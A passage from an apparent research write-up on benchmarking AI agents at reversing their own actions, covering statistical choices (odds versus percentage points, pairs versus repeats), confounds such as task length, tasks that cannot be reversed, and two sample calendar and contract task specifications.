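The choice of baseline solver also matters. A script written by someone who knows every old value shows what is possible, so it roughly measures how much of the gap between a task and its reversal comes from the environment. People with the same log and tools as the agent show what is hard to work out. But people may have weaknesses too, such as overlooking removals, and subtracting their gap from the agent's would then hide the same weakness in the agent.

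The result of the subtraction also depends on whether success is measured as a probability or as odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table shows both.

| Solver | Forward odds | Reverse odds | Odds ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (90%, 60%) | 9 | 1.5 | 6 | 30 |
| Reference solver (95%, 85%) | 19 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 10 |

Task difficulty explains a third of the agent's gap when the gap is measured in percentage points, but about two-thirds when it is measured by the logarithm of the odds ratio. The reference solver's odds ratio is 3.4, and the agent's is about 1.8 times as large.

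The scales give different results because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap in points. The reference solver's drop from 95% to 85% is only 10 points, but it triples the number of failures. The choice of scale can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the reference solver scores 99% and 95%, and an agent scores 80% and 70%. The agent has the larger gap in points, 10 against 4, but the smaller odds ratio, 1.7 against 5.2, so on the odds scale it seems less affected by the change of direction.

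Researchers should report the gap in both percentage points and odds. Percentage points show how many extra failures a user would see, while odds are often better for comparing solvers whose forward scores differ. The tasks should be hard enough to keep forward scores well below 100%. If the two scales disagree about which solver has the larger gap, researchers can't conclude from the data that either one does.

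### More pairs or more repeats

Running 12 pairs 20 times each produces 240 results per direction but is a poor substitute for testing 100 different pairs, because an agent tends to repeat its success or failure on a given task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83, always solved 10, and had mixed results on only 35.

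Suppose the true gap varies from pair to pair with standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>, and chance adds variation σ<sub>r</sub> on each run. With *T* pairs and *m* repeats, the standard error of the average gap is

√(σ<sub>p</sub>²/*T* + σ<sub>r</sub>²/(*Tm*))

Repeating each pair reduces only the error from run-to-run variation. If the standard deviations between pairs and between runs of the same pair are both 40 points, running 12 pairs 20 times each gives a standard error of 11.8 points. Running 100 pairs once each gives 5.7 points with fewer than half as many runs.

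Sah and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *UndoBench*. Treating every run as independent makes results look too certain. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which used 15 tasks with five repeats, reports that intervals calculated that way are typically about 1.5 times too narrow. Dividing the same tasks into new groups doesn't help either, because the variation between such groups doesn't measure uncertainty about new kinds of task (*Agents' Last Doubt*, 2026).

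An agent might fail twenty different calendar pairs for the same reason, such as a delete button that is hard to find in one program. Researchers should therefore draw pairs from many programs and calculate the uncertainty by program as well as by pair. Running the same pair repeatedly is still useful for measuring how reliably an agent handles it.

### Length and familiarity

A gap between forward and reverse scores can appear simply because the reverse task is longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a five-step task about 90% of the time (0.98<sup>5</sup>) and a 25-step task about 60% of the time (0.98<sup>25</sup>). These are the scores in the worked example, yet this agent has no particular trouble with undoing. Researchers can detect this effect by recording the length of the shortest known solution in each direction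 and calculating the gap separately for pairs in which both lengths are the same.

An agent may also be worse at deletion in general because it has seen many more examples of people creating meetings than deleting them. One remedy is to make deletion the forward task in half the pairs. If the agent is only bad at deleting, the gaps in the two halves then cancel out. A gap that remains is better evidence that the agent has trouble with reversal.

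Researchers can also present the reverse task as a new request. The agent starts from the same state B, with the same information about A, but nothing in the prompt or log describes the task as undoing earlier work. If the agent does better this way, the difficulty comes from the request to undo rather than from the actions required.

### Tasks without a fair reverse

Actions that no agent could reverse don't belong in the calculation of the gap. Examples are telling an outsider a secret, deleting the only copy of a file, deleting a database that only the hosting company can restore, and cutting a carrot.

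These tasks can still test whether the agent recognises that it can't undo the action and tells the user. For some, researchers can define an acceptable compensation, such as sending a correction to everyone who received a mistaken message. Researchers should report scores for compensation and restoration separately.

### Two sample specifications

The table sets out one software pair and one negotiation pair.

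| | Project review | Supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| State A | A one-to-one on Thursday at three, a free room and a private agenda | No contract, no deposit paid and no delivery booked |
| State B, built by a script and checked | The review on Thursday at three with four guests, the room reserved, the agenda shared and the one-to-one on Friday | A contract for 40 units at $1,900, a $100 deposit paid, a delivery booked and seven days left to cancel free of charge |
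| Forward request | Set up the review and move the one-to-one to Friday | Buy 40 units for at most $1,950, with a right to cancel |
| Reverse request | Undo the review and every change made for it | Withdraw from the contract and close everything connected with it |
| Unasked version | The review is in the wrong week, and the user asks for one in the right week | The contract says 400 units, and the user asks the agent to make sure that 40 arrive |
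| What counts | All calendars, the room and access to the agenda, but not notifications | Obligations, payments and deliveries, but not what the supplier has learned |
| Limits in both directions | 40 steps, with tools to create, edit and delete | Ten messages, with authority to sign and cancel |
| Later work to preserve | A colleague's booking of the same room at four | A colleague's separate order from the same supplier |
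| Likely leftovers | The room reservation or the guests' access to the agenda | The deposit or the delivery |
| Case to leave alone | Somebody has already undone everything | The user wants to withdraw only if a rival offer is better, and it isn't |
| Reference solver | A script, and office workers with the same tools and log | Experienced buyers facing the same simulated supplier |

In the negotiation pair, the supplier should be a program with fixed rules that resists once in each direction, by asking for a higher price before signing and by offering a discount before accepting the cancellation. If the supplier resisted more in one direction, that difference alone could produce the whole gap. Researchers should report this pair's result separately from those of pairs that require exact restoration, because withdrawing leads to a state accepted as equivalent to A, not to A itself.
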